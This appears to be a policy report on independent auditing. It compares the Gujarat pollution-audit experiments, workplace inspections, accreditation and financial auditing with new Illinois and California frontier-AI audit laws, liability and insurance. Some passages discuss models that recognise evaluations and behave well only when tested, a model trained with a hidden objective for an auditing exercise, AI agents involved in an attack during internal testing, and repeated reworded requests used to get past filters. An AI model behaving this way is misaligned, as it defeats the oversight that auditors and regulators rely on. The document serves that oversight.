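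Under the new arrangement, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges, which did not compete for these audits, then repeated a random 20% of the readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same points. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

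### What the repeat measurements found

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise repeat measurements at a sample of plants that still hired their own auditors. The legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors had reported that 73% of these plants were between 75% and 100% of the limit and that 7% were over it. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit.

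A reading just under the limit passes without looking suspiciously low. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, which suggests that auditors often wrote down a plausible passing number without measuring anything.

The study covered eight air and water pollutants. Its estimates for all of them together give the following picture.

| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
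|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to repeat measurements | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new arrangement therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Assuming auditors never reported a clean reading as dirty, those hired by the plants missed about 65% of violations, and 34% of the readings they passed were really over the limit. Assigned auditors missed about 14%, and 8% of their passes were wrong. Assigned auditors still fudged some results, putting 39% of particulate readings just under the limit, where the repeat measurements found 14%.

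In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both arrangements at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the researchers had assigned them than when the plant had hired them, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest auditors.

### Did the plants get cleaner?

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants with assigned auditors (a standard deviation measures the typical spread of the readings). Most of the reduction was in water pollution. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the difference to 0.11. The researchers argue against capping because those plants had long records of violations and were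 dirty on other measures too.

The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, probably because the regulator was much more likely to take severe action against them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant was at more than ten times the limit. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was over the limit by less than half, so those plants had little to fear from an honest report.

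The experiment tested its changes as a package, so it can't show how much random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements or accuracy pay each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay may have mattered. But the experiment didn't randomize who received accuracy pay or when, so other changes could have contributed to the jump. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked also became more accurate at plants that still hired them directly, which suggests that the repeat measurements may have helped.

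There are also good reasons to think the parts depend on one another. If nobody checks the readings, an auditor can take a higher fee and keep inventing numbers. Checks do less good when plants choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in work. An assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the laboratory costs has a reason to skip the measurements.

The new arrangement did not make more plants submit audits. Each year about 30% of plants under each arrangement submitted none, and the dirtiest plants in the comparison group seem to have been especially likely not to submit. New York's law has the same weakness, because employers with bad results can avoid publishing them. The experiment also lasted only two years, and with more time the people repeating the measurements might have started colluding with the auditors.

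Duflo and colleagues estimated the cost at around $1,300 per plant and, very tentatively, the benefit at $7,300. According to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study, the regulator responded in January 2015 by changing its rules so that auditors would be assigned at random and someone would double-check their work. 3ie does not mention central payment or accuracy bonuses, and without them the reform might achieve less than the experiment did.

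### More inspections, chosen by lottery

The same team ran a second experiment in Gujarat at the same time, on the regulator's own inspections. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that doubling the rate of inspection at some plants, with the extra visits chosen at random, raised compliance only slightly.

The likely explanation is that the extra inspections went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, but might visit those it expected to pollute most ten times. The random visits found fewer extreme violators, the only plants that usually faced severe penalties. Using a model fitted to the experiment, the researchers estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate depends on the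 model's assumptions, because no group of plants received additional inspections chosen by the regulator.

Assigning auditors to plants at random helped in the first experiment because plants could no longer choose a lenient auditor. Choosing which plants to inspect at random hurt in the second because it made no use of what officials already knew about where the pollution was. An examination system can assign examiners by lottery and still use judgement to decide what they examine. But the regulator's judgement in Gujarat was far from perfect. It had poor information about pollution, and the study found that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

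### Workplace inspections in the United States

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace-safety agency randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries to inspect. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in the *Science* paper on which Levine based his testimony, compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones. After an inspection, annual injuries fell by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%, relative to the comparison firms. The improvement seemed to last at least five years.

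The researchers counted injuries from insurance claims instead of the logs that firms keep for inspectors. Inspectors often make firms keep better logs, so recorded injuries can rise after a visit even when the workplace has become safer. Researchers who relied on the logs could then conclude that enforcement hurts workers. In the late 1980s, the injury rates that very large factories reported more than doubled after OSHA fined a few of them millions of dollars for bad record-keeping.

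The paper's title says "no detectable job loss", which leaves open the possibility of a small loss. Employment was 2.7% higher at inspected firms, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5% lower to 5.8% higher, so a large loss is unlikely. The estimate for sales was much less precise and is compatible with a fall of up to 8.4% or a rise of up to 8.8%.

The study was weaker than a clinical trial, to which Levine compared it. The researchers didn't have the original list from which the agency drew its lottery, so they chose comparison firms themselves by matching industry, region and size. The Department of Labor therefore classed the study as non-experimental in its own review and rated the evidence "moderate". It still thought inspections had caused at least part of the improvement, because injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

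A later study of federal inspections came closer to a true experiment and found much the same effect. OSHA ran a programme for the country's most hazardous workplaces outside construction, with injury rates two to four times the national average, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. It chose some of the inspections at random. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9%. They calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using past data to predict where an inspection would help most. The simpler rule of visiting the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have worked nearly as well. This supports the finding from Gujarat that where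 inspectors choose to go matters a great deal.

These studies measure what happens to a firm after an inspector visits. They leave out firms that improve because an inspector might come, so they could understate what an inspection programme achieves as a whole.

### Hospitals that choose their examiner

Hospital accreditation is closer to what other industries call certification. An American hospital that wants to treat patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, must show that it meets certain conditions. It can pay a private accreditor, most often the Joint Commission, or have a state agency inspect it.

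*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam et al., 2018) compared accredited and state-inspected hospitals, using records of more than four million Medicare patients at about 4,400 hospitals. Among patients with common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at state-inspected ones, a difference that was not statistically significant by the study's threshold. Readmissions were slightly lower at accredited hospitals (22.4% compared with 23.2%). Death rates after common operations were 2.4% in both groups, and patients rated the state-inspected hospitals slightly higher.

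If accreditation caused the whole difference in deaths from medical conditions, it would save four lives per 1,000 patients. But accredited hospitals tend to be larger and more urban, and statistical adjustment may not remove every effect of such differences. The study also can't show what happens without any examination, because both groups of hospitals had one. It does provide some evidence that patients don't always fare worse when a hospital pays its own examiner.

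Other research is more favourable to accreditation, but some of it doesn't show that accreditation improved care. A systematic review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, found 15 studies that reported better clinical outcomes with accreditation, five that found no benefit and none that found overall harm. The positive findings on deaths came from only two accreditation schemes, one American and one Danish, and some of them came from comparing hospitals that followed the standards closely with hospitals that did not. In one Danish study, patients at the more compliant hospitals were less likely to die within 30 days but no less likely to return urgently, according to *Comparison of Major Clinical Outcomes between Accredited and Nonaccredited Hospitals*. A well-run hospital will probably both follow the standards and keep more patients alive, so compliance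 can help a patient choose between hospitals even if accreditation improved neither.

### Why the results differ

The change in Gujarat's audits was large partly because the old system was so bad. Plants could choose an auditor who would pass them, and auditors had no reason to do the work. Government inspectors in California didn't depend on the firms they visited for business, so their inspections could be useful without a similar reform. Nobody has randomly assigned accreditors to hospitals and paid them from a central fund, so it's hard to say whether that would improve hospital accreditation.

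It also matters whether someone else can repeat the examination. A second team in Gujarat could sample the same chimney and expose an invented reading within days. Hospital examiners judge things such as whether staff follow procedures, and a second team may reach a different view because it visited on a different day or judged differently. Researchers can count deaths, but deaths also depend on how ill the patients were and on many things that no examiner looks at.

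Penalties seem to explain which plants cleaned up in Gujarat, but they aren't enough either. In the second experiment, the government chose its own inspectors, pollution was measurable and penalties were real. Doubling the inspections still achieved little, because so many of the extra visits went to plants that the regulator had little reason to punish.

### How much would carry over to AI

A government could assign AI auditors and pay them from a central fund, as some current proposals suggest. The main difficulty is finding enough auditors. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms worked. Far fewer organisations can examine a frontier model properly, so random assignment would often send the same auditor back to the same developer. Auditors also need time to learn how complex systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments in such fields should perhaps last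 longer than a year. Longer assignments would also give the auditor and the company more time to become friendly.

Repeating the measurement is harder for AI systems. Two laboratories that analyse gas from the same chimney should get nearly the same figure, but competent teams testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon may ask different questions and spend different amounts of time trying to get past its safeguards. If only one of two teams finds a danger, a regulator can't easily tell whether the other was dishonest, careless or unlucky, and so has no fair basis for cutting that team's pay.

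The problem is smaller for narrower systems. A second auditor can recalculate a hiring program's impact ratios, or run an X-ray program on the same labelled images. But the engineers in Gujarat took fresh samples, while an auditor who recalculates ratios from a spreadsheet the employer supplied will repeat any errors in it.

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested, can defeat even a well-designed repeat test. Plants in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters only on those days, but they didn't know when the engineers would return. A model that recognises tests could behave well for both examiners and lead them to the same wrong conclusion.

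Another way to check an auditor is to plant a fault and see whether the auditor reports it. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012) that recommends contracts based on such tests. These may work better for AI than for factories, because a developer can train a flaw into a copy of a model. In a similar exercise, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model from outside, failed. A regulator could use such exercises to estimate how many dangerous systems an auditor misses, which outsiders usually don't know. The estimate would be too low if planted flaws were easier to find than those that arise by accident.

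More accurate reports would also need to carry consequences. In the year before the Gujarat experiment, the regulator cut off utilities to about one in ten of the plants in the study, so plants had reason to care what an honest auditor might write. New York's bias audits and AISI's tests have no such power behind them. If New York assigned auditors to employers at random, it would probably get more accurate ratios, but employers could still ignore unfavorable ones.

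Hiring software would still be a good place to repeat the Gujarat experiment. Many employers use it, it makes thousands of decisions, and a second auditor can recalculate the results. The city could assign auditors to half of the employers, let the rest choose their own, and check a sample from both groups against fresh data. The same design would reveal little about catastrophes from frontier models. If 12 developers took part for ten years, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there would be an 89% chance of no catastrophe in either group.

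## The audit laws of 2026 for frontier AI developers

Illinois and California both passed laws in 2026 on auditing AI companies. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. California will designate and register auditors, but developers there don't have to use one. In both states the developer can choose and pay its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment.

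### What Illinois auditors will examine

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year. It passed the House by 110 votes to none and the Senate by 52 to five (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The governor signed it on 6 July despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers (Mondaq, 2026).

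Each of these companies must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it protects unreleased models from theft.

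The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied with these duties, explain any material deviations, and assess its internal controls. The company must show the auditor unredacted documents, but it may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. Without notes, an auditor will find it hard to defend a disputed finding, and nobody else can easily repeat the work.

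Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish it and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The company can first remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Officials also get the redacted version, and the company may still redact the report if they ask for access to it. The attorney general might obtain the full text through a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue.

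A bad report doesn't stop a company from releasing a model. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including when a company violates its own framework. For any company large enough to need an audit, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. Such a company may worry more about bad publicity, provided the damaging part of the report isn't redacted.

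Unlike most of the federal arrangements, the Act covers models that a company uses only internally, and the summer's break-ins happened during internal testing. The framework must address the risks of internal use, and the company must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks. The Act's rules on reporting incidents are narrower, because most of its definitions of a "critical safety incident" require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The July attack on Hugging Face might not have counted.

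### Following a framework and having a good one

An audit of this kind checks whether a company keeps its promises. The Act doesn't expressly require the auditor to judge whether those promises are enough to prevent a catastrophe.

Suppose a company's framework says that its filter must block at least 90% of requests for help with biological weapons. Before releasing a model, the company tests the filter on 1,000 such requests, and it blocks 930. The responsible executive signs off and the company publishes a summary. The auditor confirms that all this happened and reports full compliance.

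The framework is still inadequate, because a determined attacker won't give up after one refusal. If each attempt has a 7% chance of getting past the filter, and attempts are independent, someone who tries ten wordings of a request has a 52% chance of getting at least one answer, and someone who tries 50 has a 97% chance. An auditor asked to judge the framework itself would have rejected the 90% target for this reason.

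Suppose a stricter company promises to block 99.9% of these requests and blocks 99.8%. Someone who made ten attempts would have about a 2% chance of getting through at least once. The state could still fine this company for breaking its own framework, while the company with the far weaker filter would face no fine. Punishing broken promises without setting a minimum standard gives companies a reason to promise less. The Act discourages this somewhat by requiring a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and justify the change.

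An ambitious auditor could go somewhat further, because the same section of the Act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the company with the weak filter claimed that its safeguards reliably stop people from making weapons, an auditor checking compliance with the whole section could examine whether that was true. The company could argue in its defence under the Act that the claim was reasonable and made in good faith.

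There is a reasonable case for limiting the audit to compliance. Nobody has an agreed measure of how safe a frontier model must be, and a private auditor has no obvious authority to choose one. The framework is public, so scientists and journalists can criticise a 90% target themselves, but they need an auditor to tell them whether the company ran the test. This arrangement works only if the company publishes the target, but the Act lets it redact information whose disclosure would threaten public safety or reveal trade secrets.

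### California's optional audits

An earlier California bill on frontier AI, evidently the one that became the state's 2025 law SB 53, would have required audits starting in 2030. Its supporters removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on auditors on 9 September 2026. By January 2028, a state agency must set criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) expressly states that nobody has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or operate an AI system. A designated IVO must report every year on its standards, methods and funding, but not on its findings about the companies it examined.

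Earlier versions of SB 813 were more ambitious. Unlike the final law, one version called for two sets of standards from a state commission, one for meeting California's legal requirements and another for systems that substantially exceed them. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described IVOs under that version as "effectively super-auditors", able to judge whether a system went beyond the minimum.

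Lawmakers also changed the definition of a "covered AI audit". The versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that it once meant an audit of whether a system meets minimum safety, reliability or security requirements. In the law as passed, it means an audit of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" needed to comply with state law. An audit of a company's procedures supports a weaker claim than an audit of its product's safety. IVOs can still assess a model's risks directly if a developer asks them to.

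The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out covered audits, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). People can report an auditor's misconduct, and the state can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. New York has no such register for auditors of hiring software.

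Supporters of the two laws see them as groundwork. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation, told lawmakers that together they form a "thoughtful and durable framework". Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote SB 813, said AI "poses significant risks" without effective guardrails, as quoted by CIO Dive. A state that wants to require audits needs a way to decide who can do them, and California will already have one. Until audits are required, a developer that expects an unfavourable one can choose not to commission it, and the developers that volunteer will probably be the more careful ones.

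Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on 29 September that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the company's board. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. It also wouldn't excuse a company from the Illinois audit, because Illinois lets developers follow equivalent federal rules instead of its own only if those rules require independent audits that are at least as strict.

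| Measure | Must a developer have an audit? | What must the auditor examine? | What can follow a bad report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Compliance with the Act and with the company's own framework, and its internal controls | Publication with redactions, and a fine if the attorney general sues |
| California SB 813 | No | Nothing specific, although IVOs must be able to assess an AI system's risks | No penalty under this law |
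| California AB 1405 | No | In a covered audit, the controls needed to comply with state law | No penalty for the developer under this law |
| White House accord | Promised, without legal force | No legal requirement | No legal penalty |

### How sure an auditor can be

Two auditors can answer the same question on very different grounds. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers would know how much confidence an audit deserves.

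At level 1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mostly assess only one system. This is the best that outside assessment of AI achieves today, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for all frontier AI. At level 2, the auditor sees more confidential information, takes less on trust and examines the company as a whole. The paper recommends this as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

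Levels 3 and 4 would require the auditor to assume even less and to cover all of the company's systems and risks. Brundage and colleagues say neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet. Only a level 4 audit could rule out significant deception by the company.

A company might train a dangerous model in secret and show the auditor only its safer ones. An auditor who relied on the company's list of models would never learn of it. To rule this out, the auditor would have to account for nearly all of the company's computing power. If the company's records covered only 80% of it, the rest would be enough to hide a large project. The auditor would also need to check that the records were genuine.

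The first Illinois audits will probably be at level 1 or 2, so a company that lies skilfully could still pass. The Act doesn't mention levels. It requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the standards for examining frontier developers are still at an early stage. One auditor might spend a week reading policies while another spends months questioning staff and testing models, and both could report substantial compliance. However, each report must describe the auditor's methods and the information reviewed, so a careful reader may be able to tell how thorough the audit was.

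AI audits go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They want auditors to state the conditions each finding depends on, and findings to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. They also want new reviews after major releases and serious incidents. Illinois requires one audit a year, so a model could be released, gain millions of users and be replaced between audits.

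Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for a time, could keep up better. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting them, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI then reached an agreement with four outside assessors in November. An evaluator who can inspect training data and saved versions of a model, and ask engineers about them the same day, should notice things that someone who visits once a year would miss. But the arrangement is voluntary, so the evaluators depend on the company's goodwill.

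### Who pays the auditor, and for the auditor's tools

METR, the nonprofit that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, depended on OpenAI for models as well as access. OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of model use for free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR did the analysis with a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack.

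METR needed AI for this because reading the agents' 70,000 messages and files at two minutes each would take one person over 2,300 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. Few nonprofits could comfortably spend $400,000 on one investigation, so without the credits METR might have had to read only a sample.

A group that relies on a company's free credits may hesitate to offend it. A model used to analyse the conduct of a closely related model may also share its blind spots, even if nobody at OpenAI wants to influence the result. An investigator could check for shared blind spots by having people, or another company's model, reread a random sample of the messages. METR published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, so its dependence on the company didn't silence it, but outsiders can't tell whether that dependence affected the rest of its findings.

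Illinois bans auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and bans developers from making payment depend on the audit's result. California applies the same payment rule to independent verification organizations (IVOs). These rules prevent the most direct kind of bribe, but a developer can still drop an honest auditor after a year and hire a more lenient one, which is how the plants in Gujarat got favorable readings.

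American rules for auditing listed companies protect the auditor's independence more thoroughly. A committee of independent directors appoints the auditor, the partner in charge must change after five years, and the auditor can't sell the client most kinds of consulting. A company that changes auditors must promptly disclose the change and certain disagreements with the old auditor. Illinois adopted the annual audit without any of these protections.

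California's legislature also weakened a safeguard in AB 1405 before passing the bill. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit. It also bars them more generally from auditing a company if a relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, but an auditor who only hopes to work for a developer next year may not have such a relationship yet.

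Strict independence rules are harder to apply when few people are qualified to audit frontier developers. Those who are qualified have often worked for a developer, been paid by one or used its free credits. Excluding everyone with such ties could leave only auditors who understand accounting controls but not AI models. Illinois lets a firm qualify if it has experience employing or contracting with frontier safety specialists, so a large accounting firm could bring in the expertise it lacks. This would increase the number of auditors quickly, but a firm with one hired specialist may not notice when an engineer gives a misleading answer.

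AI companies will also help write California's standards. The working groups that advise the state must include engineers from competing AI companies, along with AI safety experts. Competitors may expose each other's excuses, and they know better than officials which tests are easy to pass. But they also share an interest in standards they can all meet cheaply.

### What financial auditing suggests

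Financial auditing shows what can go wrong when companies pay their own auditors. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid huge debts, and Enron collapsed the following year. Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors' work and can punish them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with power to revoke an auditor's accreditation.

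After two decades of these inspections, many audits are still poor. In 39% of the audits the PCAOB reviewed in its 2024 inspections, the auditor had approved the accounts or the company's financial controls without enough evidence, down from 46% the year before. At the four largest American firms the share was 20%, down from 26%. An auditor can approve correct accounts without checking them properly, so these figures don't show how many accounts are wrong. The board chooses many audits for inspection because it expects them to be difficult, so the average audit is probably better.

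There is fairly good evidence that the inspections help. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) studied the auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some of whom the PCAOB could not inspect because their countries refused it access. The auditors it could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in a client's controls, and their clients manipulated their earnings less. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2017) found that when inspectors criticised more of a firm's audits of financial controls, the firm then reported weak controls at more clients, including clients whose accounts were in fact wrong. Neither study was a randomised experiment, but they used different methods and both suggest that inspections improve audits.

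Inspections of auditors, like other tests, can fail when the people being tested learn in advance what will be checked. In 2019 KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, agreed to pay $50 million after senior staff obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. They used the lists to revise their paperwork before the inspectors arrived.

Neither Illinois nor California has set up anything like the PCAOB. California can investigate auditors, but its law doesn't require anyone to routinely check a sample of their work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Illinois has no register of auditors.

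An AI version of the PCAOB would also have less evidence of whether audits were sound. The PCAOB reviews hundreds of audits a year against detailed accounting rules. If 12 AI developers each had one audit a year and inspectors found three of those audits deficient, the true share of deficient audits could be anywhere from about 5% to 57%. False accounts tend to come to light because a company that invents its profits eventually runs out of cash, but a developer with weak protection against catastrophe may look no different from a careful one for years.

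### From a veto to mandatory standards

In September 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required yearly outside audits of the largest AI developers. He wrote that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He objected mainly that it covered only models that were very expensive to train, when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

The same objection applies to Illinois, which uses the computing threshold from SB 1047 and adds one for revenue. A model that needed slightly less computing power than the threshold would not be audited, even if it were very good at designing toxins. Supporters of thresholds can reply that the most capable models have generally needed the most computing power, and that there are too few qualified auditors to audit every small developer. That is a good reason to start with the largest companies, as long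 as nobody concludes that a model is harmless because it wasn't audited.

Newsom has since moved towards much stronger rules. On 18 November 2026 his administration published recommendations, summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under these, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, which answers his complaint about SB 1047. Companies would have to have their models independently tested and verified during training, development and deployment. They would also need verified plans for shutting a model down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

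Standards set by the state would close the gap in the weak filter example. If the state required filters to withstand 50 reworded requests, a company could no longer comply by setting itself an easy target. The state would then have to choose that number and keep revising it as attackers improved. Testing during training would also cover models that never go on sale. The recommendations would also let the state cap the development and use of AI systems that design their own successors without human input.

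If officials could shut a model down, a bad finding would have the consequence it lacks in Illinois. This power would work best for models that run on a company's own computers. If people have downloaded a model, or a thief has copied it, an order to the developer won't stop the copies. Officials would also have to act quickly on incomplete evidence, and a mistaken order could cut off hospitals and businesses that rely on the model.

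All of this needs new legislation, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

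## Liability and insurance in place of approval

A government can let developers release AI systems without approval or audits and make them pay for any harm the systems cause. Developers then have to weigh the cost of each precaution against the damages it might save them, and they usually know more about their own systems than any outside examiner does.

### What a precaution is worth to the company

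Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm, and a precaution costing $2 million a year would cut that chance to 0.5%. The precaution prevents $5 million of expected harm a year. If the developer has to pay for all the harm it causes, it saves that amount in expected damages, so it will spend the $2 million without a regulator requiring it. The incentive shrinks when the developer expects to pay for only part of the harm.

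| What the developer would pay for | Expected damages saved | Does the precaution pay for itself? |
|---|---|---|
| All $1 billion | $5 million | Yes |
| Only the $100 million it owns | $0.5 million | No |
| All of it, but victims can prove the cause in only 30% of cases | $1.5 million | No |
| Only the 20% of the harm that courts can compensate | $1 million | No |

Liability gives a company that owns $100 million no more financial reason to prevent $1 billion of harm than $100 million, because either would take everything it owns. Causation can also be hard to prove. The victim of a cyberattack, for example, may not know which model helped the attacker or whether the attack would have succeeded without it. An outage that costs 50 million people $20 each does $1 billion of harm, but few of them will sue. Money also can't undo deaths, and a large enough catastrophe might leave no working court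 to award damages.

The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that liability works well when companies understand their risks better than regulators do, and badly when they can't pay or can expect to escape a lawsuit. AI developers fit both descriptions, and Shavell thought such cases often call for both liability and regulation.

In a 2024 paper on tort law and catastrophic AI risk, the American law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. This would give developers a reason to prevent disasters they could never pay for. Suppose a developer with $100 million risks causing a $1 billion disaster, and accidents that do $1 million of harm each are 20 times as likely. Adding $45 million to the damages for each small accident would, on average, make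 up for the $900 million the developer couldn't pay after the disaster. However, the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and these would be 45 times as high. The proposal also depends on small accidents happening before a disaster.

### The insurer that inspected boilers

Compulsory insurance is another way to deal with companies that can't pay damages. If the developer had to carry $1 billion of cover, its insurer would expect to pay out $10 million a year without the precaution and $5 million with it. The insurer would have a reason to check whether the developer had taken the precaution and to charge less if it had. But if the insurer charged the same either way, a fully insured developer would save nothing by taking it.

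Supporters of this idea often cite the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. American boilers exploded almost once every four days in the 1850s, according to *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler* by Munich Re, which now owns the company, and many factory owners regarded explosions as acts of God. The company opened in 1866 and combined inspection with insurance. Munich Re explains that the insurance was meant to give owners a reason to have their boilers inspected and to guarantee the quality of the inspection. If an inspector passed a cracked boiler, his employer could lose a lot of money. TÜV Rheinland had no comparable financial stake in PIP's breast implants until patients sued.

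The evidence that this prevented explosions is weaker than the story's fame suggests. In April 1869, Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* printed the company's report that only one of the 2,500 boilers in its care had suffered damage that month. The damage was slight, and the company paid for the repair. But one incident in one month is consistent with yearly damage rates from about one boiler in 8,000 to one in 37. The company could also turn away dangerous boilers, so even a good long-term record wouldn't prove that its inspections made boilers safer.

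National figures don't show how much insurers' inspections reduced explosions either. By one commonly quoted count, North America had 1,300 to 1,400 boiler explosions a year by 1910, after more than 40 years of these inspections. There were far more boilers by then, so the risk from each may still have fallen. In 1905 an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Massachusetts then wrote compulsory boiler rules, engineers published a national code, and explosions became rare over the following decades. Insurers kept inspecting boilers, and many states accept their inspections in place of the government's own. Boilers therefore became safe under both insurance and regulation, and nobody can say how much each contributed.

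### Why cyber insurers did less

Insurance against hacking is a more recent test, and for years insurers rarely inspected the companies they covered. Sasha Romanosky and colleagues (2019) read the policies and pricing formulas that American cyber insurers had filed with state regulators. Some formulas took a company's security into account. Others set a flat rate or relied mainly on the company's size and industry, so better security earned it no discount.

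*The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), by the insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, makes a general case against relying on insurers, arguing that they often lack the information or the incentive to make their customers safer. An insurer that pays for research into which precautions work can't easily stop competitors from copying the results. It can also protect itself without reducing the risk, by raising prices, capping payouts or excluding the worst losses.

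Safer customers may even be less profitable for insurers. Suppose insurers set premiums 20% above expected claims. The developer in the example then brings its insurer $2 million a year above expected claims without the precaution, but only $1 million with it, once competition has pushed the premium down.

Losses from ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, rose sharply around 2020. Cyber insurers responded by raising prices, and many began to refuse companies whose staff could log in remotely with just a password. This is evidence against the strongest version of Abraham and Schwarcz's argument, but insurers demanded these precautions only after large losses. Hartford's inspectors could learn from an explosion every few days, and cyber insurers from thousands of attacks. An insurer of frontier models would have no such record of catastrophes to learn from.

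### Insuring AI in 2026

Many ordinary business policies were written without AI in mind and neither include nor exclude it, but general insurers have begun to exclude it. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude claims involving AI, though AIG said it had no current plans to use the exclusion. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover.

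Exclusions can leave a victim with nobody able to pay. But they also stop insurers from covering AI unknowingly, without charging for the risk or asking how customers control it. Brundage and colleagues urged governments to approve or reject insurers' pending requests quickly, and to require any frontier company that sells to government to carry explicit AI cover. Two of the paper's co-authors work for the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), which would benefit from that requirement.

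AIUC is one of several firms that sell specialist AI insurance. Munich Re has insured AI systems against poor performance since 2018, and Armilla, a Canadian firm, began offering AI liability policies backed by Lloyd's of London insurers in 2025. AIUC has published a standard, AIUC-1, for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. To be certified, a company must pass a review of its controls, and its agent must pass tests designed to make it misbehave. Certification can help the company get insurance.

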